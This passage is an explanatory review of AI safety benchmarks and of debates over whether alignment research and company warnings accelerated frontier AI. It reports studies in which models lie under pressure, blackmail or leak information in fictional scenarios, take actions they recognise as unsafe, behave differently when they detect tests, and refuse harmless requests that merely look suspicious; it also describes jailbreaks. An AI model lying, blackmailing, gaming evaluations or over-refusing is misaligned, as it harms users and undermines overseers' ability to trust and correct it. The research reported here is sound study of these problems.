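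GPQA and QuALITY are on the list because researchers use them to study scalable oversight. Difficult science questions unsurprisingly measure capabilities. But an oversight experiment is meant to show how much a method helps a weaker supervisor judge a stronger model's answers, and the stronger model's own score can't show that. Ren and colleagues' more serious complaint is that much scalable oversight research has turned into improving models' answers to such questions.

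### Robustness and misuse

Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to withstand inputs designed to make it fail. Older tests of it use misleading text, or text altered with, for example, typing errors or substituted words. Two of these tests, ANLI and AdvGLUE, had correlations with capabilities of 81.5 per cent and 65.5 per cent respectively. The unaltered versions of AdvGLUE's questions had a correlation of 61.7 per cent, so the alterations did little to separate robustness from capability.

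More capable chat models were, however, somewhat worse at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. For three kinds of jailbreak, the correlations between capability and resistance ranged from −28.4 to −42.8 per cent. Someone who cited a rise in ANLI scores as evidence of "robustness" could therefore mislead readers worried about jailbreaks.

WMDP tests knowledge that could help people make weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and a model gets a higher safety score for knowing less. Safety scores on its three parts had correlations with capabilities of between −81.1 and −87.5 per cent. Ren and colleagues conclude that WMDP is not prone to safety-washing, because a developer can't improve the score by making a model more capable. But the correlation is as strong as the one for ETHICS, though negative, and a developer could get a good score by releasing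 a weak model. WMDP is therefore mainly useful for checking whether a method removes dangerous knowledge while leaving a model's other knowledge intact.

The paper also gives an example of a company using an unsuitable score. BBQ, the bias benchmark, has a second set of questions whose text makes the right answer clear. Its creators meant these as a comparison for the ambiguous questions. The clear questions mostly test reading, with a correlation of 76.8 per cent, but Google DeepMind reported results on them as a safety measure for its Gemma models, possibly because of a misunderstanding.

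### The calibration example

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers it gives with 70 per cent confidence are right 70 per cent of the time. Researchers often use the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability the model gave and the outcome (1 if the answer was right, 0 if it was wrong), so a lower score is better.

Suppose two models answer yes-or-no questions. One always says it is 60 per cent sure and is right 60 per cent of the time. The other always says it is 90 per cent sure and is right 90 per cent of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores differ:

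- First model: 0.6 × (1 − 0.6)² + 0.4 × (0 − 0.6)² = 0.24
- Second model: 0.9 × (1 − 0.9)² + 0.1 × (0 − 0.9)² = 0.09

The difference arises because the Brier score is the sum of the squared calibration error and a refinement term. The calibration error is zero for both models. The refinement term in this example is p(1 − p), where p is the share of right answers, and it shrinks as a model becomes more accurate.

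Suppose a third model is also right 90 per cent of the time but always reports 100 per cent confidence. Its squared calibration error is 0.01 and its refinement term is 0.09, so its Brier score is 0.10. This overconfident model scores much better than the first one, which was perfectly calibrated.

When Ren and colleagues tested chat models on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, accuracy had a 95.5 per cent correlation with calibration as measured by the Brier score. The correlation was only 20.1 per cent with root mean square calibration error, which leaves out the Brier score's refinement term. The Brier score can still be useful for comparing two calibration methods on a single model, because the model's accuracy then stays much the same.

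Based on their results, Ren and colleagues recommend that people who create safety benchmarks report the benchmarks' correlation with capabilities and look for safety properties that don't simply improve with capabilities. They also recommend that developers not claim to have made a model safer unless they have made differential progress. They doubt that asking people to use benchmarks properly will help much, since researchers have ignored such requests before.

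### What a correlation can't show

A benchmark that tracks capabilities may still measure something that safety requires. A medical chatbot that knows more will recommend fewer dangerous doses, whatever the reason for the improvement. Ren and colleagues accept that more capable systems have fewer random accidents, and their argument is about where researchers should spend their time. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024) argues that problems which shrink as models improve can be left to capabilities researchers. The title refers to the computer scientist Rich Sutton's observation that methods which exploit growing computing power eventually beat more elaborate ones.

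This is reasonable advice for problems that will eventually be solved. But a problem that disappears in the next generation of models can still do harm in this one, so a company has to deal with the faults in the models it releases today.

A high correlation can even result from successful safety work. In a comment on the post, shash42 pointed out that newer models tend to be more capable and to have had more safety training, so capability and safety scores would rise together even if the training caused all of the improvement in safety. A researcher could also artificially lower a benchmark's correlation by choosing more models with strong safety training. adamk agreed that the correlations do not show causation and might not hold for later models or new safety techniques.

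Ren and colleagues' own data support the reader's point about training. Among base models, the correlation between capabilities and resistance to human-written jailbreaks was −79.2 per cent, compared with −31.4 per cent among chat models. The two groups did not contain exactly the same models, but further training is the obvious explanation for much of the difference. adamk and colleagues also write that the ideal would be to find training techniques that make as many safety properties as possible improve with capabilities. If developers succeeded, many good safety benchmarks would correlate highly with capabilities and so fail the paper's test.

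Another commenter, nostalgebraist, asked about the size of the improvement. A benchmark score can correlate perfectly with capabilities while rising only from 60.0 to 60.4 per cent between the weakest model and the strongest, a gain too small for anyone to advertise a model as safer. adamk conceded that the paper could have explained this better. There is also a technical objection to the capabilities score, which is calculated by principal component analysis. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) points out that this method, unlike some alternatives, does not give a model of the data that researchers can test. This probably matters little for the largest correlations, since adamk thought a plain average of the benchmarks would have led to similar conclusions.

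The age of the models is a bigger problem. The strongest ones included Llama 3 70B and Mixtral 8x22B, which the paper's appendix shows were already well behind OpenAI's GPT-4o. Correlations can also change direction. Larger models at first did worse on TruthfulQA because they were better at repeating popular misconceptions, but even larger ones did better. adamk and colleagues predicted that the same might happen with sycophancy.

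### Low correlations and bad benchmarks

Ren and colleagues say that a low correlation with capabilities does not make a benchmark good. A list of random numbers would have almost no correlation with capabilities, and it would measure nothing. Later research gives examples of what can go wrong.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examines four safety benchmarks for agents. In one of them, R-Judge, a model reads records of agents' behaviour and labels each one safe or unsafe. The main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its "unsafe" labels that are correct. About 53 per cent of the records are unsafe, so a program that labels every record unsafe scores 0.69 out of 1. Five of the 21 models tested scored lower, although all of them could tell safe from unsafe records to some extent.

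AgentHarm, another of the four, tests whether agents will carry out harmful tasks. It counts a failed attempt as safe, so an incompetent agent can look well behaved. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, was the safest of 18 models by this measure, but on R-Judge it labelled only 4 per cent of the harmless records as harmless.

Refusals are also hard to interpret. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analysed eight safety benchmarks with statistical methods that psychologists developed for human exams. The study collected answers from 192 models and used 134 of those models to look for common factors. A single "safety" factor explained only 47 per cent of the variance between models, while three factors (strictness in refusing requests, truthfulness, and the handling of harm that depends on context) explained 77 per cent.

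Strictness and truthfulness were almost unrelated. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones that merely looked suspicious, with correlations of roughly 70 per cent. A company could therefore raise a model's score on one safety benchmark, but lower it on another, by making the model less useful. The study did not compare these factors with capabilities, so it does not test Ren and colleagues' main result. But its results are a strong reason not to treat "safety" as a single quantity.

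Benchmarks can also miss the harms that matter most. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81 per cent tested only risks that researchers had already defined. Only 36 distinguished between more and less severe harm. The paper recommends multiplying a model's failure rate on each type of request by how often users make that type of request. In its data, Claude 3 Haiku failed to refuse 4.9 per cent of requests for hateful content and 15.2 per cent of requests for sexual content, about three times the rate. But users asked for sexual content over 40 times as often, so the formula gives about 130 times as many expected failures for sexual content. (The paper prints a smaller figure for sexual content than its formula gives.) The formula does not measure how much harm each failure does.

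### Newer results on capability and safety

Some of the same researchers followed their own advice by building a benchmark for honesty. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) first puts a model in a situation where it has a reason to say something false, such as writing a misleading press statement. It then asks about the same fact several times in a neutral way to find out what the model believes. The model is lying if its statement under pressure contradicts that belief, whether or not the belief is true.

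Across 27 models, the computing power used in training had a correlation of 87.3 per cent with accuracy and −59.9 per cent with honesty. TruthfulQA mixes accuracy and honesty together, while these results separate them. However, the scoring may explain part of the negative correlation, because the honesty score counts only lies against a model, and a model with no consistent belief about a question can't be caught lying about it. Small models may therefore look honest partly because they have fewer consistent beliefs to contradict.

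Studies of agents differ on whether more capable models are safer. *LPS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer through long tasks, found that more capable models were generally safer, though still far from reliable. *PropensityBench* (2025) found little relation between general capability and a model's tendency to choose unsafe actions. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the worst models and Claude 4 Sonnet among the better ones, although users rated both highly for general ability. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of 40 benchmarks, cites several in which more capable models were easier to attack or misbehaved more. It also describes agents that recognise an action as unsafe and take it anyway, which is a good reason to distrust tests that measure only whether a model recognises unsafe actions.

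Newer models are not consistently safer. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compared old and new models from nine product families in the same 40 scenarios. The new model misbehaved less in five families and more in four.

Small samples may explain some of the disagreement. Wang and colleagues at first found a strong trade-off between two of their benchmarks, with a correlation of −64 per cent across seven models, but the correlation was 2 per cent across 18. They also tested whether models would blackmail people or leak information in fictional scenarios. More knowledgeable models behaved worse, with a correlation of −44 per cent across 21 models, but this weakened to −16 per cent across 40. The estimate of −16 per cent is too uncertain to rule out −44 per cent. Ren and colleagues' sample of 26 models is also small, and many of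 the models belong to the same few families, so the correlations of around 80 per cent are much more reliable than those near the 40 per cent line.

All these results depend on models behaving normally during a test. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried to detect models that don't by looking for improbable patterns of answers, such as failing easy items while passing hard ones. Their method caught at least 80 per cent of cases in which a model had been told to be extra careful on only some questions, but it also wrongly flagged about 10 per cent of ordinary models. A model that had learned by itself to recognise tests might be harder to catch.

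### Measuring differential progress

Ren and colleagues' correlations describe benchmarks, so researchers need a separate comparison that accounts for capabilities to find out whether a particular model or technique has made differential progress.

One method is to measure how far a model is from the trend. Suppose that among existing models, each extra point of capability goes with two extra points on a safety benchmark. A new model gains three points of capability and ten of safety. The trend predicts six of those ten points, and the other four suggest differential progress. Even a benchmark that correlates strongly with capability can be informative if the developer reports the result this way. But the existing models have had safety training too, so the four points measure progress beyond what the usual amount of safety work produces.

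Wang and colleagues used a statistical version of this method. After adjusting for models' general knowledge, they found a correlation of 72 per cent between AgentHarm and a separate test of resistance to jailbreaks. The estimate comes from only 19 models, and the true figure could plausibly be as low as 17 per cent. The result suggests that AgentHarm measures something other than general knowledge. But both tests measure whether a model helps with harmful requests, so the correlation doesn't show that a model with a good AgentHarm score is safe in other ways.

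A more direct method is to change the safety training and keep the model the same. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) compared safety-trained models with versions whose tendency to refuse had been removed, and separately compared small models with large ones. A good measure of safety should differ much more in the first comparison than in the second. Ratings of how far a model cooperated with misuse showed this pattern. Ratings of how realistic a scenario seemed depended strongly on the model's size and not on its safety training, so they would be useless as evidence of safety.

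These comparisons work well for judging a technique's immediate effect on a model, but they can't show whether the technique also speeds up AI development by attracting investment.

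## Whether alignment research has sustained frontier development

A safety technique that works on one model can also make AI in general more attractive to customers, investors and staff. Some critics think this side effect has been enormous, and that alignment research has helped keep frontier development going. When campaigners call for a halt, companies can answer that they will make AI safe while they build it, and these critics think alignment researchers make that answer believable.

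The argument has four premises:

1. A campaign to stop AI development needs a public that sees no safe way to continue.
2. Safety work gives the public the impression that there is one.
3. Safety work makes models more useful, which brings in customers and money.
4. Safety work draws talented people into the companies.

The conclusion is that safety work sustains the development that safety researchers set out to make safe.

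The premises about the public are psychological. The claim about usefulness is partly historical, because it depends on who built products such as ChatGPT and why, and partly causal, because it is true only if the money would not have come otherwise. The claim about recruitment is also causal, but testing it requires finding out what people believed when they took their jobs.

The premise about a safe way to continue is too strong as stated. People can believe that safe AI is possible and still want development to stop until somebody proves it, as the Statement on Superintelligence asks. The argument needs only the weaker claim that reassurance makes people less likely to support a halt. Even if this weaker claim were false, the claims about usefulness and recruitment could still support the conclusion.

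Much of the historical case comes from Richard Ngo's *What just happened?*, published in August 2026, which describes his former colleagues at DeepMind and OpenAI, and sometimes himself. He argues that people who keep achieving the opposite of what they say they want, which he calls pessimization, should not have great power. He does not claim to know that faster progress has been bad for the world.

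### From human feedback to ChatGPT

Around 2018, researchers proposed three similar approaches to scalable oversight. Christiano's iterated amplification would combine many AI systems that imitate people into a more capable one. Geoffrey Irving proposed debate, and Jan Leike, then at DeepMind, proposed recursive reward modelling, in which AI systems help people judge the next system. All three justified RLHF as a first step, but Ngo writes that the next step more or less never happened. He knows of only two attempts at more principled oversight research at OpenAI, and neither made much progress.

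RLHF replaces a written goal with people's choices. In the version that Christiano and his co-authors published in 2017, people compared pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour. A second model learned to predict which clip they would prefer, and the agent trained to score well with that model. In one early experiment, a simulated figure learned to do backflips. People had to give feedback on less than one per cent of the agent's interactions, which made the method practical to use with the best systems of the time. Ngo thinks a far-sighted capabilities researcher would have done much the same work. That is fair, but an alignment researcher would also have wanted a method that needed little human feedback.

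Amodei, then at OpenAI, told the journalist Karen Hao in 2019 that he wanted a language model strong enough to discuss human values with the people giving it feedback. The early models were bad at following instructions. Irving later recalled that the team struggled for a while and then decided, "let's just make the language models stronger."

Amodei used 10,000 of the best chips available for GPT-3. According to Hao, researchers at the time considered a few dozen a lot. Some colleagues wanted to scale up more gradually. Hao reports that Amodei wanted to build bigger models as fast as possible but not release them immediately. A lead over competitors would give OpenAI time to make its models safe, though it could also alert them to what was possible.

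Christiano eventually ran OpenAI's language model alignment team, according to Filan (2021), who interviewed him. The company's work on applying RLHF to language models culminated in InstructGPT. Developers first trained a model on good answers written by people (supervised fine-tuning), then used RLHF to adjust it towards answers that people preferred.

OpenAI reported that the people it paid to judge answers preferred those of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The smaller model can't have contained more knowledge, so the result suggests that training a model to answer well can help users more than making it bigger.

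It is less clear how much of the credit belongs to RLHF. If the larger model had received no tuning, the result might show only that any tuning helps. Ngo says it had received supervised fine-tuning, which would make the comparison much stronger evidence for RLHF. But this is his reading of a figure in the paper, and the OpenAI announcement he quotes just calls the model GPT-3. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, also pointed out that the small model had been trained on labelers' preferences, so it may partly have learned to please labelers. Ngo at first thought this made little difference, but later conceded that it could bring the hundredfold figure "a long way down".

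By 2021, John Schulman, who had co-written an early paper on AI safety, was working at OpenAI on WebGPT, a language model that could browse the internet. Ngo remembers Schulman arguing that a model able to look things up would be more honest, and several researchers joined the project because they cared about alignment. But a commenter who was on OpenAI's reinforcement learning team recalls telling everyone involved that this was a bad theory of how to help. According to Ngo, ChatGPT inherited much of WebGPT's code, and a member of the team described ChatGPT to him as "WebGPT minus the Web".

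Ngo has withdrawn one accusation, that Amodei was unwilling to hold back even the 2020 paper on scaling laws, which showed how predictably language models improve with more data, computing power and parameters. Commenters replied that OpenAI had withheld the paper for about six months, and one said they had heard from a well-placed source that Amodei opposed publishing it. Ngo admitted that he had inferred Amodei's attitude from the fact that Amodei was the paper's senior author.

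Ngo also softened his judgement of RLHF. Yudkowsky, who is scathing about most alignment work, had praised an early OpenAI paper that used RLHF to train models to summarise text, because the researchers had realised that the method would break down if they relied on it too heavily and had measured how much it did. Ngo said this might move him a little towards thinking that the work was "a reasonable bet at the time".

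### DeepMind and Anthropic

The few people at DeepMind who took AGI seriously mostly expected it to come from agents that learn by acting in virtual worlds. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, thought language had limited value without experience of the real world. Irving arrived from OpenAI in October 2019 and argued that text contains the knowledge of people who have that experience. In 2020 he and Jack Rae started work on Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model.

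Irving then led the development of Sparrow, a conversational model that DeepMind tuned with RLHF. The Sparrow paper's title refers to improving the "alignment of dialogue agents". Ngo considers the project important for Gemini, Google's later family of models. Hassabis had expected reinforcement learning to be too easy a solution, but concluded, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot."

Alignment researchers clearly helped build DeepMind's language models, but DeepMind might have built them anyway. OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 in June 2020, eight months after Irving joined DeepMind, and Hao reports that DeepMind put more resources into language models because of GPT-3.

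Ngo recalls people at DeepMind arguing that language models were a safer route to AGI than reinforcement learning. He doubts they meant it, because anyone who feared reinforcement learning had a good reason not to pioneer RLHF. That inference is weak, because RLHF adjusts a model that has already learned from human writing, and someone could reasonably think that safer than an agent that learns everything from rewards. Sam Marks of Anthropic still thinks language models are the safer route, and that RLHF was the right thing to study first.

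In its early papers, Anthropic aimed to train an assistant that was "helpful, honest, and harmless". Ngo complains that work on helpfulness merged with capabilities research, while work on harmlessness merged with content moderation. Of the six kinds of harmful output listed in one paper, he considers only leaking personal information clearly non-partisan. Readers with different politics may disagree with him about the other five, which include offensive language and disinformation. His complaint about harmlessness is about what companies count as safety, and it doesn't show that they built AI faster as a result.

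Ngo's complaint about helpfulness does concern the speed of AI development, and he thinks the same thing is happening again with Anthropic's work to automate alignment research. A model that is good at alignment research will probably be good at capabilities research too. Ngo suggests that if companies had tried to automate alignment research a few years earlier, they might well have invented reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering.

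### How much difference RLHF made

In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defended his work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) eight weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. He thinks the simplest plausible approach to alignment is to have people evaluate what an AI does and train it to act in ways they rate highly. He expects simple versions to run into trouble, because consequences are hard to evaluate and a hostile AI could act too quickly for anyone to correct it. He also says that progress on RLHF is not automatically progress on alignment.

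The main dispute took place in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for capabilities as an extra $10 billion of investment, and that most of its success was due to RLHF. Christiano thought this far too high until he learned that Habryka was comparing the $10 billion with total AI investment of $200 billion to $500 billion. On that basis, it was an increase of only 2 to 5 per cent, which Christiano thought might bring AGI forward by one or two weeks. He estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks.

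Habryka replied that this money would go more directly towards AGI than most AI investment, and so would speed it up perhaps three to five times as much. That would raise Christiano's estimate of one or two weeks to roughly 3 to 10 weeks. Habryka also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to the race between companies. When the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users in two months, he raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by half.

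Both men were guessing in early 2023, before most of the AI boom. The enormous investment since then makes an estimated delay of a few weeks look low, but only if ChatGPT caused much of that investment. Later models might have attracted it anyway.

ChatGPT's effect is also not the same as RLHF's. Christiano argued that supervised training on good conversations would have worked about as well. There are four main pieces of evidence:

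- **Two OpenAI models.** OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 with supervised fine-tuning and text-davinci-003 with RLHF. Christiano had seen comparisons suggesting that the newer model was only modestly better. But the older one had trained on outputs that human reviewers rated highly, so it used human feedback too. The two may also have started from different data.
- **The interface.** ChatGPT was free and easy to use, which could explain much of the excitement. Against this, a commenter who had tested text-davinci-002 in conversation found ChatGPT much better on the day it came out.
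- **Bing's chatbot.** Microsoft's chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, became notorious for unhinged replies. Habryka took it as a sign of what happens without RLHF. Ngo states as a fact that Microsoft did not use RLHF, but Habryka was relying on a guess by the writer Gwern Branwen.
- **Other developers.** Christiano was confident that Schulman would have used RLHF or something equally good anyway. Habryka answered that Schulman cared about safety and might have held back if someone had argued forcefully that RLHF would speed up commercialisation.

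If Habryka is right about Schulman, a norm among alignment researchers could have stopped both men. This would then be an example of the self-fulfilling belief Ngo describes, that someone else would do the work anyway.

Another commenter argued that Christiano's work on RLHF either made no difference, because other people would have developed it anyway, or did harm by advancing capabilities. Christiano rejected both options. He replied that most inventions would have come eventually, so a researcher's main effect is to bring them sooner or in a different form, and that any harm from this has to be weighed against the benefits.

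The claim about usefulness also applies beyond RLHF, because companies need obedient AI both as a product and to write their own software. A commenter on *What just happened?* argues that companies can't deploy models they can't align, because the resulting lawsuits and regulation would leave them less money for the next model. If so, neglecting alignment would have slowed development, though perhaps only after someone was hurt.

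Whether alignment research does more good than harm depends partly on who uses the results, because an obedient AI will help with dangerous research if its operator asks. But if the greatest danger is that nobody can specify a powerful system's goals properly, making AI more obedient could still reduce the overall risk. Someone can also accept that alignment work speeds up product development and welcome this, because the public then learns sooner what AI can do.

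### Reassurance and recruitment

There is much less evidence about reassurance, but a commenter on *What just happened?* who joined DeepMind's communications and policy staff in 2018 gives one example. The commenter says the guidance for researchers asked about existential risk was to dismiss such talk as science-fiction alarmism, say that DeepMind's AI would be safe by design because experts were building it, and steer the conversation towards benefits such as better health. Changing this guidance took months of internal argument.

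A company was using its experts to make people worry less, as the counter-narrative argument predicts. But the same commenter says people like Irving helped change the company's attitude after they joined. Safety researchers therefore also made it easier for the company to admit the danger.

Another commenter argues similarly that if everyone worried about extinction had avoided the companies, campaigners would have no warnings from chief executives to quote and would seem like complete outsiders to senators. The employees' letter in 2026 supports this, since it attracted attention because its signatories worked at AI companies. People who do safety work can therefore alarm the public about the technology even while their work reassures it about a company's plans.

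The most direct argument against joining is Joe Rogero's *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, in which he always advises against working at a frontier developer. He says the vast majority of safety work there "enables or excuses continued scaling" without solving the hard problems of alignment. RLHF led to marketable chatbots, for example, and developers can use tests of dangerous capabilities as targets for improving their models. He answers five reasons people give for joining:

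- **To make discoveries about alignment.** Rogero is glad of some of the companies' research, but expects them to use whatever they can to advance capabilities. They may also forbid researchers to take insights elsewhere.
- **To blow the whistle.** New recruits are unlikely to see the most sensitive information. Whistleblowers usually get only one chance, and there may be no single moment at which the danger becomes obvious to outsiders.
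- **To steer the company.** Many of OpenAI's safety-minded staff tried this and left.
- **To gain experience.** Anyone good enough for these companies to hire can probably do good research somewhere else.
- **To take the place of someone less careful.** This assumes that the new recruit can make AI meaningfully safer and that policy work is hopeless, and Rogero rejects both assumptions.

He is too pessimistic about employees' influence from inside, at least when they act together, since both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed their letter of July 2026. He argues against working for these companies, but not against technical safety research in general, and he recommends independent groups, including METR, Apollo Research and Redwood Research.

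The careers organisation 80,000 Hours takes the opposite view in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?*, arguing that some roles can reduce risk even if the company as a whole increases it, and that the companies' resources may help people do better work. This is a good defence of a job in alignment or security, but it does not cover everyone who joins because of the company's reputation for caring about safety.

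*Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* criticises 80,000 Hours for its list of jobs for tackling the world's most pressing problems, which included product engineering and IT support at AI companies and described Anthropic as a safety and research company. The post also claims that most readers of the list know little about the possible problems with such jobs. If that is right, safety research can help a company hire people who never do such research. The post adds that managers can move safety staff to work they never signed up for.

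In his exchange with Ngo, Marks said that a recruiter could tell a candidate for a capabilities job that joining Anthropic would indirectly support safety research like his own. Marks would not want his work used this way, but his policy is to write about subjects he knows and stay out of disputes between groups. Ngo replied that he was more worried about how researchers come to believe their own work is good for the world.

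### Incentives and self-deception

Self-deception is psychologically the simplest explanation. Jan Kulveit, whose Prague group kept quiet about its ideas for making models more capable, thinks people's beliefs shift until the well-paid option seems harmless or even helpful, and that few knowingly help to build something dangerous for money. Clever people are not immune, because they invent better justifications. He would rather change the incentives than ask people to keep making sacrifices.

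A commenter objected that anyone who wants to avoid hastening everyone's death only has to avoid working at a frontier developer, as most people already do. The objection is true but leaves out the people Kulveit has in mind, who want to work on alignment and also want money, colleagues and respect. Daniel Kokotajlo has a reputation for integrity partly because he left OpenAI and warned the public about it. Kulveit points out that if Kokotajlo had been even more far-sighted, he would never have joined, and nobody would have noticed.

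Ngo presents Christiano's defence of RLHF as an example of motivated reasoning. He says the original version did not mention ChatGPT, and Christiano ignored his own team's striking result with the 1.3-billion-parameter model. These are serious omissions, but Christiano discussed ChatGPT at length in the comments, and he may have thought the result was unimportant or unreliable.

The careers of the other people Ngo discusses are hard to explain by ambition alone. Christiano and Jacob Hilton, who worked on WebGPT, left OpenAI for the Alignment Research Center, a small organisation that works on theory. Ngo answers that people gain little by staying at a famous company after a few years. Irving left DeepMind for the AI Security Institute. He concedes that safety work in companies speeds up AI, but not that it did more harm than good.

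Ngo proposes that people by default treat an argument as rationalisation if it relies on guesses about what would otherwise have happened, unless the person making it has shown a lot of integrity. A commenter, Lukas, thinks this rule would exclude too many useful plans. The rule would count against the conclusion that alignment research has sustained frontier development, since that conclusion relies on the same kind of guess.

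Marks accepts that he would have made many of the same choices as Christiano, and that he should change course if those choices made things worse. He doubts that they did, because today's models could have turned out worse. They could have been able to do much more damage if they tried, reasoned in a form nobody can read, or been useless for work that a computer can't check, such as investigating another model's behaviour. Marks thinks alignment researchers deserve some of the credit for the better outcome, whereas Ngo attributes most of it to luck.

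Marks also has a test for his own motives. If he would be happy for every AI company to read his research, he is probably not doing it to help Anthropic win. He admits he publishes less than he used to, partly because some of the work makes models more valuable and colleagues might object. He compares researchers in his position to engineers who make weapons more accurate to spare civilians, knowing this also makes their army more effective. Ngo likes the comparison and adds that such weapons might attract so much investment that the war becomes worse.

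### Evidence about what would have happened

Timing can't show that alignment research caused the AI boom. RLHF came before ChatGPT, and ChatGPT came before the surge in investment, but computing power was growing throughout. The order of events would be the same whether RLHF was essential, slightly helpful or one of several methods that would have worked. Alignment research and the boom may also share a cause. People who expected AGI soon had reasons both to worry about safety and to bet on bigger models, so the same people would have been involved in both even if neither had caused the other.

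Researchers could measure RLHF's contribution to the product by taking a base model from 2022, tuning one copy with supervised learning and another with RLHF on the same budget, and letting ordinary users choose between them. Using people who had not labelled the training data would deal with Barnes's objection. The experiment would show how much RLHF improved the chatbot, but not how investors would have reacted to a worse one.

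Hao reports that after GPT-3 came out, Google's leaders did not adopt a proposal to pool the company's computing power for one giant model, but ChatGPT led them to declare a "code red". This suggests that a popular product did more than published research to start the race. Dated internal plans from Google, Meta and other companies could show whether anyone without an interest in alignment was close to releasing a similar chatbot.

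Cases in which people held back ideas give a rough idea of what restraint can achieve. Ngo writes that a researcher known as Janus discovered chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its reasoning, more than a year before it became mainstream, but did not publicise it widely. Other people spread the technique, so Janus's restraint delayed it by at most that interval. A year's delay would still be valuable if it applied to each of several major ideas.

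It is also hard to predict who would benefit from restraint. Amodei has said that Anthropic had a usable chatbot before ChatGPT and held it back to avoid speeding up the race. OpenAI then took the market. A commenter suggests that if Anthropic had released first, it might have had more political influence than OpenAI, though the race might also have started sooner.

Estimates of the overall effect differ partly because people compare the present with different alternatives. One commenter thinks the AI safety community brought progress forward by two to four years at most. Christiano's estimate of a few weeks is far shorter, but it covers only a single product launch. Another commenter, Tom, doubts that alignment would be in a better state if the safety community had never existed. He thinks it might be better, at any given level of AI capability, if the same people had existed but refused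 to work on capabilities. Someone could therefore believe both that the community has done good overall and that its members made a serious mistake by helping to build the models.

The psychological premises would be easier to test. Researchers could run a survey experiment like Hoes and Gilardi's, describing a company's safety research to some participants and not to others, then asking whether they support a pause. They could also tell a third group that the company's safety researchers fear a catastrophe, to see whether the warning cancels out the reassurance. To test the premise about recruitment, companies could find out what safety-minded applicants they narrowly rejected did next. If most went to other frontier developers, one company's reputation for safety did little to enlarge the industry's workforce. If most went into independent research or left AI, that reputation probably drew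 in people who would otherwise have stayed out of the industry.

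## Whether company warnings and commitments restrain development

Several critics think AI companies profit from warning that their products could cause a catastrophe, even though such warnings might frighten off customers and invite strict rules. These critics also think the commitments companies make alongside the warnings are too weak to slow development. Events in 2026 allow a partial test, because some of those commitments became expensive to keep.

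### Why a warning might sell

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, argues that people who warn of existential risk help the companies they fear. It says their warnings make AI look powerful and worth investing in, distract from its faults, and encourage the idea of an arms race with China. The institute compares this to the Streisand effect, in which trying to suppress something makes more people notice it.

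O'Sullivan's Noema essay *The Politics Of Superintelligence* calls the prophecy of superintelligence "less a warning about machines than a strategy for power". He argues that executives who warn of disaster present themselves as humanity's reluctant guardians, a role that requires huge investment and little regulation, and that their safety teams, often staffed by people who believe in existential risk, give them moral cover. His main example is the OpenAI board's attempt to dismiss Altman in November 2023 over concerns about his candour. Employees who had joined to save humanity threatened to leave unless he returned, Microsoft offered to hire them, and the board gave in. The episode shows who held power at OpenAI, but it is weaker evidence that the employees' concern for humanity was insincere, since they may have thought the board was wrong about Altman.

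In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) argue that long-term risk is a convenient subject for a company. They reason that its profits are safe if superintelligence stays under control and no longer matter if it doesn't, so the company loses nothing in the near term by discussing the risk. Rules on present harms, however, would cost it money now. Loi and colleagues say they take long-term risks seriously and object only to the outsized attention that superintelligence receives. But their argument leaves out the cases in between. AI that briefly escapes control can cost a company a great deal without ending the world, and a government that believes the warnings may impose expensive rules long before superintelligence arrives.

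Other critics think the companies want rules that would hurt their rivals. *Is AI safety a smokescreen?* (Legum, 2026) quotes the venture capitalist Roger McNamee, who suspects Anthropic and OpenAI of looking for a way to have the government ban competing open-source products. Kristy Loke, who researches AI governance at King's College London, told Tom's Hardware that the call for pacing came at a "very suspicious" time, just as Chinese models were undercutting American ones, though she also thinks the companies' safety concerns are partly real. In the same article, Max von Thun warns against letting the companies form a "safety cartel".

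*Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (Associated Press, 2026) reported similar suspicions in September, shortly before the US midterm elections. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the investment data firm PitchBook, said the leading companies were protecting themselves from competitors by presenting themselves as the safest choice for investors and suppliers. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, complained that people were again talking about existential risk instead of military AI, which already kills people.

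Daniel Kokotajlo, who fears an AI catastrophe and had advised Coxon before Coxon resigned from Anthropic, was suspicious of the companies' talk because he thinks it weakens the political will to act on the danger. He wants more action to prevent extinction, whereas Shoker wants less talk of it.

An Anthropic spokesperson answered that the company had been calling for regulation for several years, since well before its stock market listing. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had recently paused training of its most advanced models. Both spokespeople cited their companies' conduct, which is a better guide than the tone of a warning.

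### What each version predicts

The critics are describing several mechanisms, and each should leave different traces.

| How warnings help a company | What should follow |
|---|---|
| They make its products look powerful | It warns most loudly when addressing investors |
| They turn attention from present harms | It talks about future AI and avoids current incidents |
| They bring rules that suit large companies | It supports rules that burden rivals and resists rules that bind itself |
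| They calm demands for a halt | It endorses principles and resists deadlines and penalties |

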